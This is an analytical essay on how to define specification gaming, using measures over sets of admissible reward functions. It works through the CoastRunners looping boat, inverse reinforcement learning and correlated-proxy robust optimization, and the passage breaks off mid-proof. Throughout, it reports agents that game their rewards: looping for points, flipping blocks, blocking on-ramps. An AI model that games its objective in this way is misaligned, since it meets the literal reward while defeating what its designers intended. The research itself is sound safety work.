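# Judging specification gaming by performance under most admissible rewards: the choice of measure

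## What the definition says and why "most" needs a measure

Specification gaming is behaviour by an AI system that meets the literal terms of its objective without achieving what its designer wanted. Many researchers call it reward hacking. The definition here follows the wording of *Specification gaming* (2020) by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, who had collected around 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead.

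The best-known case of specification gaming comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still outscored human players by 20 percent on average.

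That figure comes from a single post. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the story ten years later in *AI Finds A Way*, but they quote the original number and add no new measurement. (They also call CoastRunners an Atari game, whereas OpenAI places it in Universe, its own software for training agents.) The post gives no raw scores and no count of runs or human players, so the 20 percent is best read as a first-hand report of one experiment.

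Hardly anyone would call the looping boat a success, but it is harder to state the rule by which it fails. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped Lego block with Move 37, the strange and brilliant move AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and concede that such solutions lie on a spectrum with no objective way to tell the good ones from the bad. Researchers who run experiments still need some rule. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, discussed below, uses one that relies heavily on the word "unintended".

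*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines specification gaming as an action that the developers or users did not intend and that an evaluation function scores highly. Anyone can check the second condition by looking at the score, but the first can be applied only where people already agree on what the developers intended.

### One true reward

The formal version needs a few terms. A reward function R gives a number to each state of the environment, or to each action taken in a state. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation, possibly at random with set probabilities. The return of a policy p under R is the expected sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

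J(p, R) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s and a are the state and action at each step. The return is also the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's reward times the discounted number of visits p makes to it, so it is linear in the reward.

We can judge a return of 40 as good or bad only by comparing it with another return. The natural comparison is the return of a baseline policy b, the ordinary behaviour that the suspect policy replaced. For the boat, b sails the course and finishes.

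*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. The definition compares a proxy reward, which the designer wrote down, with the true reward, which captures what the designer wants. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if switching from some policy in the set to another raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable.

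Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. If the designer rewards only the attic, the pair of true and proxy rewards is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns 1 under the proxy and cleaning just the other two rooms earns 0, while their true values are 1 and 2. If the designer rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no two choices of rooms are ranked in opposite orders by the proxy and the true reward.

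That second, happier case depends on letting the robot choose only among fixed lists of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stochastic policies, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or the two rank all policies identically. (Their abstract mentions only the first exception. The theorem itself includes the second.)

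The argument is short if policies may also depend on the past. Suppose two rewards, neither of them constant across policies, never rank two policies in opposite orders. Then some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. A mixed policy tosses a weighted coin once at the start, then follows the best policy on heads and the worst on tails. As the chance of heads rises from 0 to 1, the mixed policy's return under each reward rises from the minimum to the maximum, so it ties with any given policy q at exactly one chance of heads under each reward. If these two chances differed, a mixed policy with a chance between them would beat q under one reward and lose to it under the other, contrary to the assumption. So the two chances are equal for every q, and the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Policies that depend only on the current state need a longer proof.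 *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem differently, and its only correction to the earlier work concerns finite sets of policies.

Hackability is therefore too easy to satisfy as a test of behaviour. Almost any proxy forms a hackable pair with almost any goal, and Skalse and colleagues warn that a hackable pair is far from a guarantee of hacking. A judge looking at a particular boat should ask the narrower question of whether its policy beats the baseline under the stated reward and falls short of it under the true one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines hacking by a similar baseline comparison.

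### A designer without a true reward

All of this assumes that somebody can supply the true reward, which is possible in a laboratory. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses a toy boat race on a five-by-five grid, where each step subtracts 1 from the reward and entering an arrow tile from the right side adds 3. The environment also keeps a score, hidden from the agent, that rises with each clockwise move around the track and falls with each counter-clockwise one. A boat that steps on and off a single arrow tile keeps collecting the 3 while its hidden score stays at zero. This is clearly gaming, because the researchers settled the intent when they wrote the hidden score. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) likewise adopts the pairing of proxy and true reward, and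 deliberately builds in a gap between them to measure it exactly.

The designers of the CoastRunners experiment had only a verbal description of the goal, with no hidden score behind it. As most humans understand the game, the goal is to finish quickly and preferably ahead of the other players. This description doesn't specify how many targets a finish is worth, or how many seconds a place in the ranking is worth, so many different reward functions fit it equally well. More serious tasks have the same gap. Laidlaw and colleagues mention the self-driving car, whose designer must weigh arrival time against passenger comfort and compliance with traffic laws. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes formal rewards as attempts to capture the designer's "informal intent", and Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as an observation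 about what the designer wants, interpreted in the context in which it was written.

There are two ways to understand the gap. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, assume that a designer with enough time could write down their own preferences, and until then is merely uncertain which specification is right. They call this specification uncertainty and represent it by a probability distribution over the true reward. On this reading, the one-reward definition has an answer that nobody can currently work out. The other reading is that the designer has never formed a rate of exchange between finishing and points, so there is no true reward yet to be uncertain about, and the definition has no answer.

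Either way, the judge can fall back on the admissible set, which contains all the reward functions compatible with what is known of the designer's intent. The judge must then combine the comparisons under these rewards into one verdict. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) take every reward that has a given correlation with the proxy under ordinary behaviour, and train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This caution is sensible in training, but it seems too harsh as a standard for judging whether a policy is gaming, since a single eccentric reward in the set would be enough to count the policy as gaming. Marklund and colleagues average the return over their distribution of rewards, so a few rewards with very large values can outweigh all the others.

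### The definition over a set

A rule based on "most" avoids both problems. Let A be the admissible set, b the baseline policy, and p a policy that beats b under the stated reward. Call p poor under R if J(p, R) < J(b, R). Let m be a measure on A, that is, an assignment of weights to subsets of A in which the weights of non-overlapping parts add and the whole of A weighs 1. Then p games the specification if

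m({R in A : p is poor under R}) > 1/2.

The quantity on the left is the poor share. No published work appears to state the definition in this form, and it is best taken as a natural generalization of the one-reward case. Whenever p is poor under R, switching from b to p raises the stated return and lowers the return under R, which makes the stated reward and R a hackable pair in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. The poor share is the total weight of the admissible rewards for which this happens. If A contains a single reward, the share is either 0 or 1, and the definition reduces to the baseline comparison described above.

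The share doesn't measure how far a policy falls short, so a policy that falls slightly short under rewards with 51 percent of the weight counts as gaming even if it does very well under the other 49 percent. Someone who cares about the size of losses should prefer an average. The threshold of one half comes only from the ordinary meaning of "most", and a judge deciding whether to shut a system down might want a different one.

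The poor part is the set of rewards R for which J(p, R) < J(b, R). Return is linear in the reward, so this set lies on one side of a flat boundary in the space of reward functions, and it is easy to tell which rewards belong to it. The only difficulty is choosing the measure m.

### Counting and weighing

With a finite list, m hardly seems necessary. Suppose the designer and the judge agree on five candidate rewards and the policy is poor under three. Three out of five is most. A measure is at work even here, the one that gives each entry a weight of one fifth, but nobody needs to mention it so long as everyone accepts the list and agrees that each entry counts once. (If the judge splits one entry into two slight variants, the fractions change. That is why the list has to be an agreed one.)

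Counting can't define "most" when the candidate rewards form a continuum. Multiplying by ten pairs each number between 0 and 1 with exactly one number between 0 and 10, with none left over, so the two intervals have equally many points even though the second is ten times as long. The same holds for any two intervals, however short or long. If a policy is poor on one stretch of a continuum and fine on the rest, the two stretches contain equally many rewards wherever the boundary falls, so counting can't determine whether the policy is poor under more than half of them.

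Giving every reward the same weight does not define "most" when the set of rewards is infinite. The weights must total 1, but if each reward weighed one in a million, a million and one of them would already exceed that total. The same happens with any positive weight, so each reward must weigh zero, and this does not determine what an interval of rewards should weigh. Even the list 1, 2, 3, … cannot be weighted equally under the usual rules for measures, because if each member weighed zero, the whole list would too.

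Comparing two intervals of rewards by length already uses a measure, and the lengths depend on the numbers used to label the rewards. Relabelling the same rewards can change which interval is longer. Testing a finite sample does not avoid the problem. A judge who tries a thousand rewards from the continuum and counts the bad ones must first decide how densely to sample each region, which amounts to choosing a measure, even if the judge never states it.

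### The boat example

A constructed example, loosely based on CoastRunners, makes the problem small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the designer has settled only that finishing the race and scoring points both count for something. The admissible rewards are

reward = finish + L × points,

where "finish" is 1 if the boat completes the course and 0 if it does not, and L may be any number from 1/20 to 20. The baseline boat finishes and collects 1 unit of points on the way. The looping boat never finishes and collects 1.2 units. Only the 20 percent margin comes from OpenAI. The range of L is invented, and the example leaves out speed, rank, fires, collisions and discounting.

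L is the worth of an ordinary run's points, measured in finishes. The points are worth a twentieth of a finish at L = 1/20 and twenty finishes at L = 20. The stated reward counts only points, so the looping boat beats the baseline by 1.2 to 1. The admissible rewards also count finishing, so the baseline earns 1 + L and the looping boat earns 1.2 × L.

| L | Baseline return | Looping return | Is looping poor? |
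|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 1.05 | 0.06 | yes |
| 1 | 2 | 1.2 | yes |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | no (a tie) |
| 20 | 21 | 24 | no |

The boat gives up one finish by looping and gains 0.2 units of points, which are worth 0.2 × L. The gain is smaller than the loss exactly when L is below 5, so looping is poor for every L from 1/20 up to 5 and not poor from 5 to 20. This boundary depends on the reported margin. If the agent had outscored human players by 10 percent, the boundary would be at L = 10, and with a margin of 25 percent it would be at L = 4.

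## Fixing the admissible rewards and finding verdicts that need no measure

Suppose the looping boat collected 1.04 units of points instead of 1.2. It would still lose one finish by looping but would gain only 0.04 × L, so it would be poor for every L below 25. No admissible L exceeds 20, so this boat is poor under every admissible reward. Every measure gives the whole set a weight of 1, so the boat's poor share is 1 under any measure. A boat that finishes and collects 1.1 units beats the baseline by 0.1 × L under every admissible reward, so its poor share is 0 under any measure.

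A judge can find such unanimous verdicts without trying every reward. The difference J(p, R) − J(b, R) is linear in R, so over an interval of L it takes its largest and smallest values at the ends. The 1.04 boat falls short of the baseline by 0.998 at L = 1/20 and by 0.2 at L = 20, so it falls short everywhere in between. More generally, if a set of rewards is closed and bounded, a policy is poor under all of them when the largest difference is below zero, and under none when the smallest difference is zero or more.

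If the judge lets L run up to 30, the 1.04 boat beats the baseline at the top of the range by 31.2 to 31. Its poor share can then be anything from 0, under a measure concentrated above 25, to 1, under a measure concentrated below 25. The verdict on the finishing boat with 1.1 units doesn't change, because only a negative L could overturn it. But the case against the 1.04 boat depends on the claim that no designer of this race would value an ordinary run's points at more than 25 finishes, and the judge needs to justify that claim.

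### Rewards that explain demonstrated behaviour

One way to fix the admissible rewards is to infer them from behaviour. If the designer, or an expert the designer trusts, has shown how the task should be done, the judge can admit every reward that would explain the demonstration. This inference is called inverse reinforcement learning, and the rewards that fit the demonstration form the feasible set.

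Which rewards fit the demonstrations depends on how the demonstrator chooses actions. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses three models. In the simplest, the demonstrator's policy maximizes return under the true reward. The other two allow for mistakes. In one, the demonstrator maximizes return plus a bonus for randomness. In the other, the probability of each action grows exponentially with the best return still obtainable after it.

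Under the first model, if the demonstrator's policy reaches every state, the feasible rewards are exactly those of the form

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] + A(s, a)

Here s′ is the next state and V may be any function of the state. A is zero for the actions the demonstrator takes and zero or negative for all others. When we add up the discounted rewards of a run, the V terms cancel except for V at the starting state. Every policy starts there, so V adds the same amount to every return. A suspect policy's return therefore differs from the demonstrator's only by the A terms, weighted by how often the suspect takes actions the demonstrator avoids, and is never higher.

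If the demonstrator is also the baseline, no policy beats the baseline under any feasible reward. The verdict is nearly unanimous only because the judge assumed from the start that the demonstrator plays perfectly. A judge who built the feasible set from human games of Go could at best rate Move 37 as equal to human play.

In the boat example, if a demonstrator finishes when they could have looped, their choice is optimal only for L up to 5, so the demonstration rules out exactly the rewards under which looping wins. This inference is reasonable if the demonstrator knew about the lagoon, but not otherwise.

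The two models with mistakes let another policy improve on the demonstrator. If the judge knows the demonstrator's exact action probabilities and how error-prone the demonstrator is, then A has a single possible value for each action and only V remains free. V cancels from every comparison in the original environment, so all feasible rewards give the same answer there about whether a given policy beats a given baseline. They start to give different answers when the agent moves to an environment with different transitions, because the V terms no longer cancel. Lazzati and Metelli study this problem. Their typical case is an agent that learns from demonstrations in a simulator and must then act in the real world, perhaps under extra constraints.

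### Rewards correlated with the stated one

Often nobody has demonstrated the task, but the designer has written down a reward, presumably for a reason. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that designers picture a range of ordinary behaviour and choose a reward that captures the goal within that range. One of their environments simulates traffic in which a few autonomous cars drive among humans. As long as everyone drives normally, a high average speed goes with short commutes. But an agent that maximizes average speed blocks the on-ramps, so the highway flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

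Their formal condition is that the stated and true rewards have a correlation r above zero over the state-action pairs that a base policy visits, with each pair weighted by its discounted number of visits. The admissible set that Liu and colleagues use follows from this condition, with the stated reward known and r fixed. A convenient way to write its rewards is

R = M + σ (r S + √(1 − r²) Z)

S is the stated reward, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the baseline's visits. Z is any function that has the same mean and standard deviation on those visits and is uncorrelated with S. M and σ are the mean and standard deviation of R on those visits, and Liu and colleagues give them the same values for every reward in the set.

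This set can never yield the verdict "poor under all" against a policy that beats the baseline on the stated reward. For r below 1 and any Z, the two rewards that use Z and −Z average to M + σ r S. The policy beats the baseline under that average because it does so under S, so it can't be poor under both rewards. This argument needs no measure. The set can still clear a policy unanimously, but its inability to return "poor under all" is a serious limitation for judging specification gaming, where every suspect policy beats the baseline on the stated reward.

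### What counts as poor

Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a language model trained on a flawed reward may produce mediocre answers without obviously hacking anything, so a definition needs a threshold below which the true return counts as poor. They set it at the base policy's return because the designer could have used that policy instead.

In their experiments, the line separates the clear cases well. When they trained agents on the stated reward with nothing keeping them near the base policy, the median true return fell from −2,280 to −57,380 in the traffic simulator. In a small gridworld, where a robot waters tomatoes but also earns reward for standing in a sprinkler, it fell from 5.86 to 2.35. It also fell below the baseline in their three other environments.

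A more demanding judge could compare the policy with the best achievable one. The policy's regret under R is the best achievable return under R minus the policy's own return. The judge might call a policy poor if its regret exceeds some limit, or if its return is less than some fraction of the best return.

These tests can give different verdicts on the same agent. In a simulated pandemic where the agent sets lockdown rules, Laidlaw and colleagues' base policy had a true return of −12.26, their regularized agent reached −11.17, and an agent trained directly on the true reward reached −2.65. The regularized agent passes the baseline test by about 1. But it falls about 8.5 short of the best of these returns, so with a regret limit of 5 it would be poor, as would the base policy.

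The boat example shows how far the boundary can move. Suppose the boat could also circle for a while and then finish with 1.15 units of points, compared with 1.2 for looping and 1 for finishing. This third policy earns 1 + 1.15 × L, which is the best return for every L below 20 and ties with looping at 20, so the looping boat's regret over that range is 1 − 0.05 × L.

| Test for the looping boat | Poor when |
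|---|---|
| Earns less than the baseline | L is below 5 |
| Regret above 0.4 finishes | L is below 12 |
| Earns less than 80 percent of the best return | L is below about 2.9 |

For example, at L = 10 the baseline earns 11, looping earns 12 and the third policy earns 12.5, so looping beats the baseline but still has a regret of 0.5.

A practical advantage of the baseline test is that only the sign of the difference matters, so multiplying a reward by ten or adding the same constant to both returns doesn't change the verdict. Regret does grow tenfold when the reward is multiplied by ten, so a regret limit means little until the judge has fixed the units of every reward in the set. A fraction of the best return depends on where zero lies. A policy that earns 8 out of a possible 10 is at 80 percent, but adding 10 to both numbers puts it at 90 percent.

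The best achievable return may also be unknown. In the tomato gridworld, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward, which should have set the upper limit, but it reached 8.54 while their regularized agent reached 9.17. A judge who took 8.54 as the optimum would compute a negative regret for the regularized agent.

### The worst admissible reward

To establish that a policy is poor under none of the rewards in a set, the judge needs its return under the worst of them. For the correlated set, Liu and colleagues compute that return as the inner step of their max-min problem:

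max over p of [ min over R in the set of J(p, R) ]

Multiplying returns by 1 − γ makes J a weighted average of the rewards a policy collects. The inner problem has an exact solution, even though the set of admissible rewards is infinite.

The baseline earns M under every reward in the set. The suspect policy earns M + σ (r g + √(1 − r²) z), where g is its average of S and z its average of Z. Since g is the policy's gain over the baseline on the stated reward, in standard deviations, it is the same for every reward in the set, and finding the worst case only requires minimizing z.

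How low z can go depends on how differently the two policies behave. For each state-action pair, let w be the suspect's share of visits divided by the baseline's share. The chi-squared divergence, written χ², is the average of (w − 1)² over the baseline's visits. It is zero if both policies visit every pair equally often, and it grows quickly when the suspect spends time where the baseline rarely goes. The lowest possible z is −√(χ² − g²). The g² comes off because Z has no correlation with S, so it can't exploit the part of the change in behaviour that lines up with the stated reward. The worst return is therefore

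M + σ [ r g − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²) ]

Liu and colleagues derive this formula with Lagrange multipliers. It rewards doing well on the stated objective and penalizes departing from the baseline's behavior, and the correlation r determines the relative weight of the two.

Their guarantee is that if the true reward lies in the set and the suspect never visits a pair that the baseline never visits, the suspect's true return exceeds the baseline's by at least σ times the bracket. When the bracket is zero or more, the suspect is not poor under any reward in the set.

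For a policy that beats the baseline on the stated reward, the bracket is positive exactly when g is larger than √(1 − r²) × √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues had earlier proved a lower bound of a different size, but it is positive under the same condition, so the same policies pass both tests. The condition is strict. A policy that gains half a standard deviation on the stated reward with a χ² of 1 passes only if r is above about 0.87.

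Liu and colleagues tested their method in the five kinds of environment that Laidlaw and colleagues had used:

- In the traffic simulator, the stated reward uses speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, while the true reward has commute time in place of speed.
- In the pandemic simulator, the stated reward leaves out the political cost of lockdowns.
- In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, the agent gives insulin. The stated reward tracks the patient's expected costs, and the true one tracks health risk.
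- In the tomato gridworld, the stated reward includes the bonus for the sprinkler.
- In the last environment a language model answers prompts. A reward model with 70 million parameters provides the stated reward and one with 8 billion parameters stands in for the true reward.

Liu and colleagues mainly compare their method with occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), developed by Laidlaw and colleagues, which maximizes the stated return minus a multiple of √χ². Outside the language-model case, both methods estimate the visit ratio w with a discriminator, a network trained to tell the new policy's visits from the baseline's. Liu and colleagues found that the original ORPO trained this network too little, so they added a version that trains it longer. The table gives the worst returns they report, on a scale where the baseline scores 0.

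| Environment | r | ORPO | ORPO, longer training | Max-min method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 0.4 | −1.84 | not applicable | −0.10 |

The max-min method has the highest worst-case return in every environment except the tomato gridworld, where the longer-trained ORPO does better. But all of these returns are negative, and the baseline would score 0, so it beats all of these policies in the worst case, including those trained for worst-case return. The guarantee therefore does not support a "poor under none" verdict for any of them.

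Results are much better under the true reward. The max-min policies beat the baseline in all five environments, for example scoring −750 against −1,004 in traffic and 8.24 against 5.96 in the gridworld. ORPO does better than the max-min policies in traffic (−666), in the gridworld (9.10) and with the language model, but slightly worse with glucose. In the pandemic simulator it falls below the baseline (−12.84 against −12.01). The worst-case verdict is thus far harsher than the results under the true reward, as one would expect with a set of admissible rewards this broad.

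The sizes of the worst returns also deserve some caution and are probably less reliable than the ordering of the methods. Liu and colleagues evaluated their max-min policy for traffic and got worst returns of −2,795 at r = 0.1, −268 at 0.3, −82 at 0.5 and −22 at 0.9. These figures rise steeply at first and then level off, but under their formula the worst return of a fixed policy rises faster and faster as r grows. Estimation error may explain the mismatch, since the figures come from 200 sampled runs and an estimated visit ratio.

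The judge must also choose r, which the formula doesn't specify. Liu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one that gave the highest worst-case return in each environment. This is defensible when tuning an agent, but a judge who did it would be choosing the admissible set to favor the agent being judged. They acknowledge that no principled method exists and suggest estimating r, with a confidence interval, from a sample of state-action pairs for which somebody can supply the true reward. That would help a designer who can score individual state-action pairs but can't write down a general rule.

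A second version of their method shrinks the set to rewards that are weighted sums of known features, with no negative weights. When the features are those of the stated reward, the policy trained this way has a worst return of +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic simulator. These results finally give a unanimous verdict of "poor under none", at least on the state-action pairs that the evaluation counts. Repeating the pandemic evaluation with political cost, the feature missing from the stated reward, lowered the worst return to −0.17. As with the 1.04 boat, the policy hadn't changed, but adding one feature to the set removed the unanimous verdict.

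### Behaviour the baseline never shows

The guarantee applies only to policies that stay within the state-action pairs the baseline visits, and Laidlaw and colleagues' bound has the same condition. This is because M, σ and r are all averages over the baseline's visits, so a pair the baseline never visits has no weight in them. A reward can therefore take any value at such a pair and remain in the correlated set.

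Laidlaw and colleagues see this freedom as a strength of the definition, because in real cases of reward hacking the stated and true rewards often differ enormously in unusual situations. But it prevents a unanimous verdict on any policy that has a positive probability of visiting even one state-action pair the baseline never visits. Such a policy scores arbitrarily far below the baseline under some admissible rewards and arbitrarily far above it under others, so it is neither "poor under all" nor "poor under none". This holds for the boat circling in its lagoon, which an ordinary run never does, and also for a brilliant new racing line. Specification gaming tends to involve novel behaviour, so the correlated set tends to give no unanimous verdict in the cases the judge most needs to decide.

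A baseline that goes everywhere once in a while removes the infinity but not much of the problem. Say that a fraction of one in a million of the baseline's visits fall on a certain pair, that the stated reward there is unremarkable, and that r is 0.4. The formula then allows the reward at that pair to lie about 900 standard deviations below the mean. The verdict on a policy that spends all its time there would depend on how much random exploration somebody had put into the baseline. (Liu and colleagues' baseline in the tomato gridworld does include 10 percent random actions, to leave room for improvement.)

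To get finite numbers, they leave unvisited pairs out of the worst returns in the table above and report separately how much time each policy spends on them. For the gridworld they also give a corrected figure, which charges a minimum possible reward, R_min, for each unvisited pair:

| Method | Corrected worst return in the tomato gridworld |
|---|---|
| ORPO | −1.51 + 0.00025 × R_min |
| ORPO, longer training | −1.09 + 0.0000309 × R_min |
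| Max-min method | −1.37 + 0.0000101 × R_min |

They conclude that the max-min policy is more robust because it spends the least time on unvisited pairs. By their figures, though, it outperforms the longer-trained ORPO only if R_min is below about −13,500, on a scale where one standard deviation of the baseline's rewards is 1. Whether watering tomatoes could produce a reward that low depends on the task and can't be determined from the correlation.

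In the other simulators, it is unclear which pairs count as unvisited, because positions, speeds and glucose levels vary continuously and an exact state hardly ever occurs twice. Liu and colleagues treat a pair as unvisited when the discriminator's output becomes infinite. This never happened in the pandemic and glucose simulators, and they suspect that the discriminator may have missed rare events.

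### Regret without a bound

A judge who prefers regret to a baseline can also look for the worst case. Minimax regret selects the policy whose largest regret over the admissible set is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli describe a recent method that applies this rule to the feasible set, and show by example that it fails unless somebody first bounds the set.

The example has a starting state with three actions. A demonstrator who always picks the best policy chooses the first action. The agent must then act in a new environment where that action keeps it in the starting state forever. Two families of rewards each have a parameter k that can be arbitrarily large.

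1. The first reward pays nothing for any action in the starting state and k per step everywhere else. In the demonstrator's environment it makes all policies equally good, so it is feasible. In the new environment, an agent that sticks to the first action earns nothing, while one that leaves collects k at every later step. The regret of staying is kγ/(1 − γ).
2. The second reward pays k for the first action and in one other state, and nothing elsewhere. It is feasible too. In the new environment, an agent that always takes the second action earns nothing, while one that repeats the first action collects k forever, so the regret is k/(1 − γ). A similar reward deals with the third action.

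With γ = 0.9 and k = 1, the two regrets are 9 and 10. With k = 1,000 they are 9,000 and 10,000, and nothing in the demonstration limits k. Randomizing doesn't help, because under the second reward an agent that takes the first action with probability q has a regret of (1 − q)k/(1 − γ), which also grows without limit. Every policy therefore has infinite worst-case regret, so every policy counts as a solution and the rule can't be used to choose between them.

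The problem here is scale. Multiplying a reward by a thousand doesn't change how it ranks policies, so a perfect demonstrator would behave identically and the larger reward is feasible whenever the smaller one is. Rescaling wouldn't affect a baseline comparison, which depends only on the sign of the difference. In the example, the two rewards would still disagree, because leaving beats staying under the first reward and staying beats the second action under the second reward, but the disagreement would be the same at every k.

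Lazzati and Metelli describe a method that restores finite regrets by restricting the reward of every state-action pair to the range from −1 to 1. They object that nobody knows what bias this restriction introduces compared with some other bounded region. They also note that the calculation is hard in general, because the judge has to maximize regret, which is a convex function of the reward. They propose priors over rewards instead.

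Minimax regret can give a strange answer even when the set of admissible rewards is bounded. If looping and finishing are the only options and L lies between 1/20 and 20, the looping boat's largest regret is 0.99, at L = 1/20, and the baseline's is 3, at L = 20. Minimax regret therefore ranks the boat that never finishes above the baseline. This happens because the example sets the value of a finish at 1 under every admissible reward, so the largest gaps occur under the rewards that give points the most value.

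A judge can thus avoid putting a measure on the rewards, but only by making other choices that play a similar role. Minimax regret needs a boundary for the set and a common scale for the rewards in it. The correlated set needs a value of r and a baseline whose visits weight the state-action pairs, and those weights are a measure over state-action pairs instead of rewards. The plain baseline comparison needs the least because it ignores scale, but it still needs a boundary. It gives no unanimous verdict for the original looping boat, with its 1.2 units of points.

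## How parameters and scales can reverse the verdict

The original looping boat is poor for L below 5 and not poor from 5 to 20, so its poor share depends on how much weight the measure gives to rewards with L below 5. A judge who knows nothing more about the designer may not want to favour any value of L. The obvious neutral choice is a uniform measure, which gives equal weight to intervals of equal length. L ranges from 0.05 to 20, so the poor share is 4.95/19.95, or 24.8 percent, and looping does not count as gaming under this measure.

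Suppose a colleague instead measures the worth of a finish in ordinary runs' points. This is K = 1/L, which also runs from 1/20 to 20. Looping is poor when K is above 1/5, so a uniform measure on K gives a poor share of (20 − 0.2)/19.95, or 99.2 percent, which would make looping a blatant case of gaming. The two judges admit the same rewards, agree about which make looping poor, and have both tried to be neutral.

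### Five labels for the same rewards

Other labels are just as reasonable. Dividing a reward by 1 + L makes its two coefficients add up to 1, which gives w × finish + (1 − w) × points, with w = 1/(1 + L). A judge could spread the weight evenly over w. A judge who thinks in ratios, and so treats going from L = 1 to 2 as the same size step as going from 10 to 20, would spread the weight evenly over log L. Someone who draws the reward as an arrow, one unit along a finishing axis and L units up a points axis, might spread the weight evenly over the arrow's angle, arctan L.

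| Uniform in | Label at L = 1/20 | Label at L = 5 | Label at L = 20 | Poor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.05 | 5 | 20 | 24.8% |
| 1/L | 20 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 99.2% |
| w = 1/(1 + L) | 0.952 | 0.167 | 0.048 | 86.8% |
| log L | −2.996 | 1.609 | 2.996 | 76.9% |
| arctan L | 2.86° | 78.69° | 87.14° | 90.0% |

Each share is the distance between the labels at 1/20 and 5 divided by the distance between the labels at 1/20 and 20. For w, this is (0.952 − 0.167)/(0.952 − 0.048), or 0.786/0.905 with less rounding.

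The change-of-variables formula covers all five cases. Let u = h(L) be any smooth label that always rises or always falls as L grows. A measure that is uniform in u has the following density in L:

f(L) = |h′(L)| / |h(20) − h(1/20)|

The weight of an interval of rewards is the area under f over that interval. The slope h′ appears in f because an interval of rewards covers more of the label's range where the label changes quickly. If the label is L, the density is constant. If the label is 1/L, the density is proportional to 1/L²; for w, it is proportional to 1/(1 + L)²; for log L, to 1/L; and for arctan L, to 1/(1 + L²). A judge who spreads weight evenly over 1/L puts 160,000 times as much density at L = 1/20 as at L = 20, probably unintentionally.

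Looping counts as gaming under four of the five measures, but we shouldn't treat this as a majority vote. The uniform measures on the square root, square and cube of L give poor shares of 47.4, 6.2 and 1.6 percent, and adding them to the table would split the measures four to four.

Renaming the rewards does not by itself change the result. The judge who started with a uniform measure on L can rewrite that measure in terms of K, with a density proportional to 1/K², and the poor share stays at 24.8 percent. *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (2026) makes the same point about an old puzzle in geometry, where the problem changes when someone assumes the new coordinates are uniformly distributed.

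The judge could spread weight over both numbers in the reward instead of over their ratio, but would then have to choose a region to spread it over. If the reward is a × finish + b × points, the judge can draw the pair (a, b) uniformly from a region of the plane and keep only the pairs whose ratio b/a lies between 1/20 and 20. The poor share is 86.8 percent for the triangle where a and b are positive and add up to at most 1, the same as for w. It is 90.0 percent for a quarter of a disc, the same as for the angle, and 92.1 percent for a square. The verdict is the same for all three, but the share depends on the region's shape, and nobody has any reason to prefer one shape over another.

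Lazzati and Metelli use an example to show how limiting every reward to the range from −1 to 1, which confines the reward functions to a cube, can introduce bias. An agent has two actions in each of two states. In the first state it can stay or move to the second state, which it can never leave. Consider the policy of staying in the first state and taking action 1 if the agent is ever in the second. When the discount factor is close to 1, this policy is optimal only if the reward for staying is at least the reward for action 1 in the second state, and that is at least the reward for action 2. Three independent uniform numbers fall in a given order one time in six, so the policy is optimal on a sixth of the cube (a volume of 8/3 out of 16). An even division among the four deterministic policies would give it a quarter. Moving to the second state is optimal on two thirds of the cube, because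 the agent can then choose the higher of two rewards, whereas staying gives it only one.

### A label for every share

Let L run over a closed interval, and suppose that the poor rewards contain some shorter interval and the remaining rewards contain another. Then for any number t strictly between 0 and 1, there is a smooth label with a smooth inverse under which the uniform measure gives a poor share of exactly t.

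To prove this, we first show that every smooth positive density is uniform under some label. Let f be a smooth density that is positive on the whole interval and has total area 1, and let h(L) be the area under f up to L. Then h rises from 0 to 1 with slope f. Since the slope is never zero, h has a smooth inverse, so it can serve as a label. By the change-of-variables formula, the uniform measure in h has density f in L. It then remains to find a density with a poor share of t.

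Take a density f₁ with almost all its area inside the poor interval and a little everywhere else, and a density f₂ with almost all its area inside the other interval. If the leftover areas are small enough, the poor share is above t under f₁ and below t under f₂. Now mix them:

f = c f₁ + (1 − c) f₂

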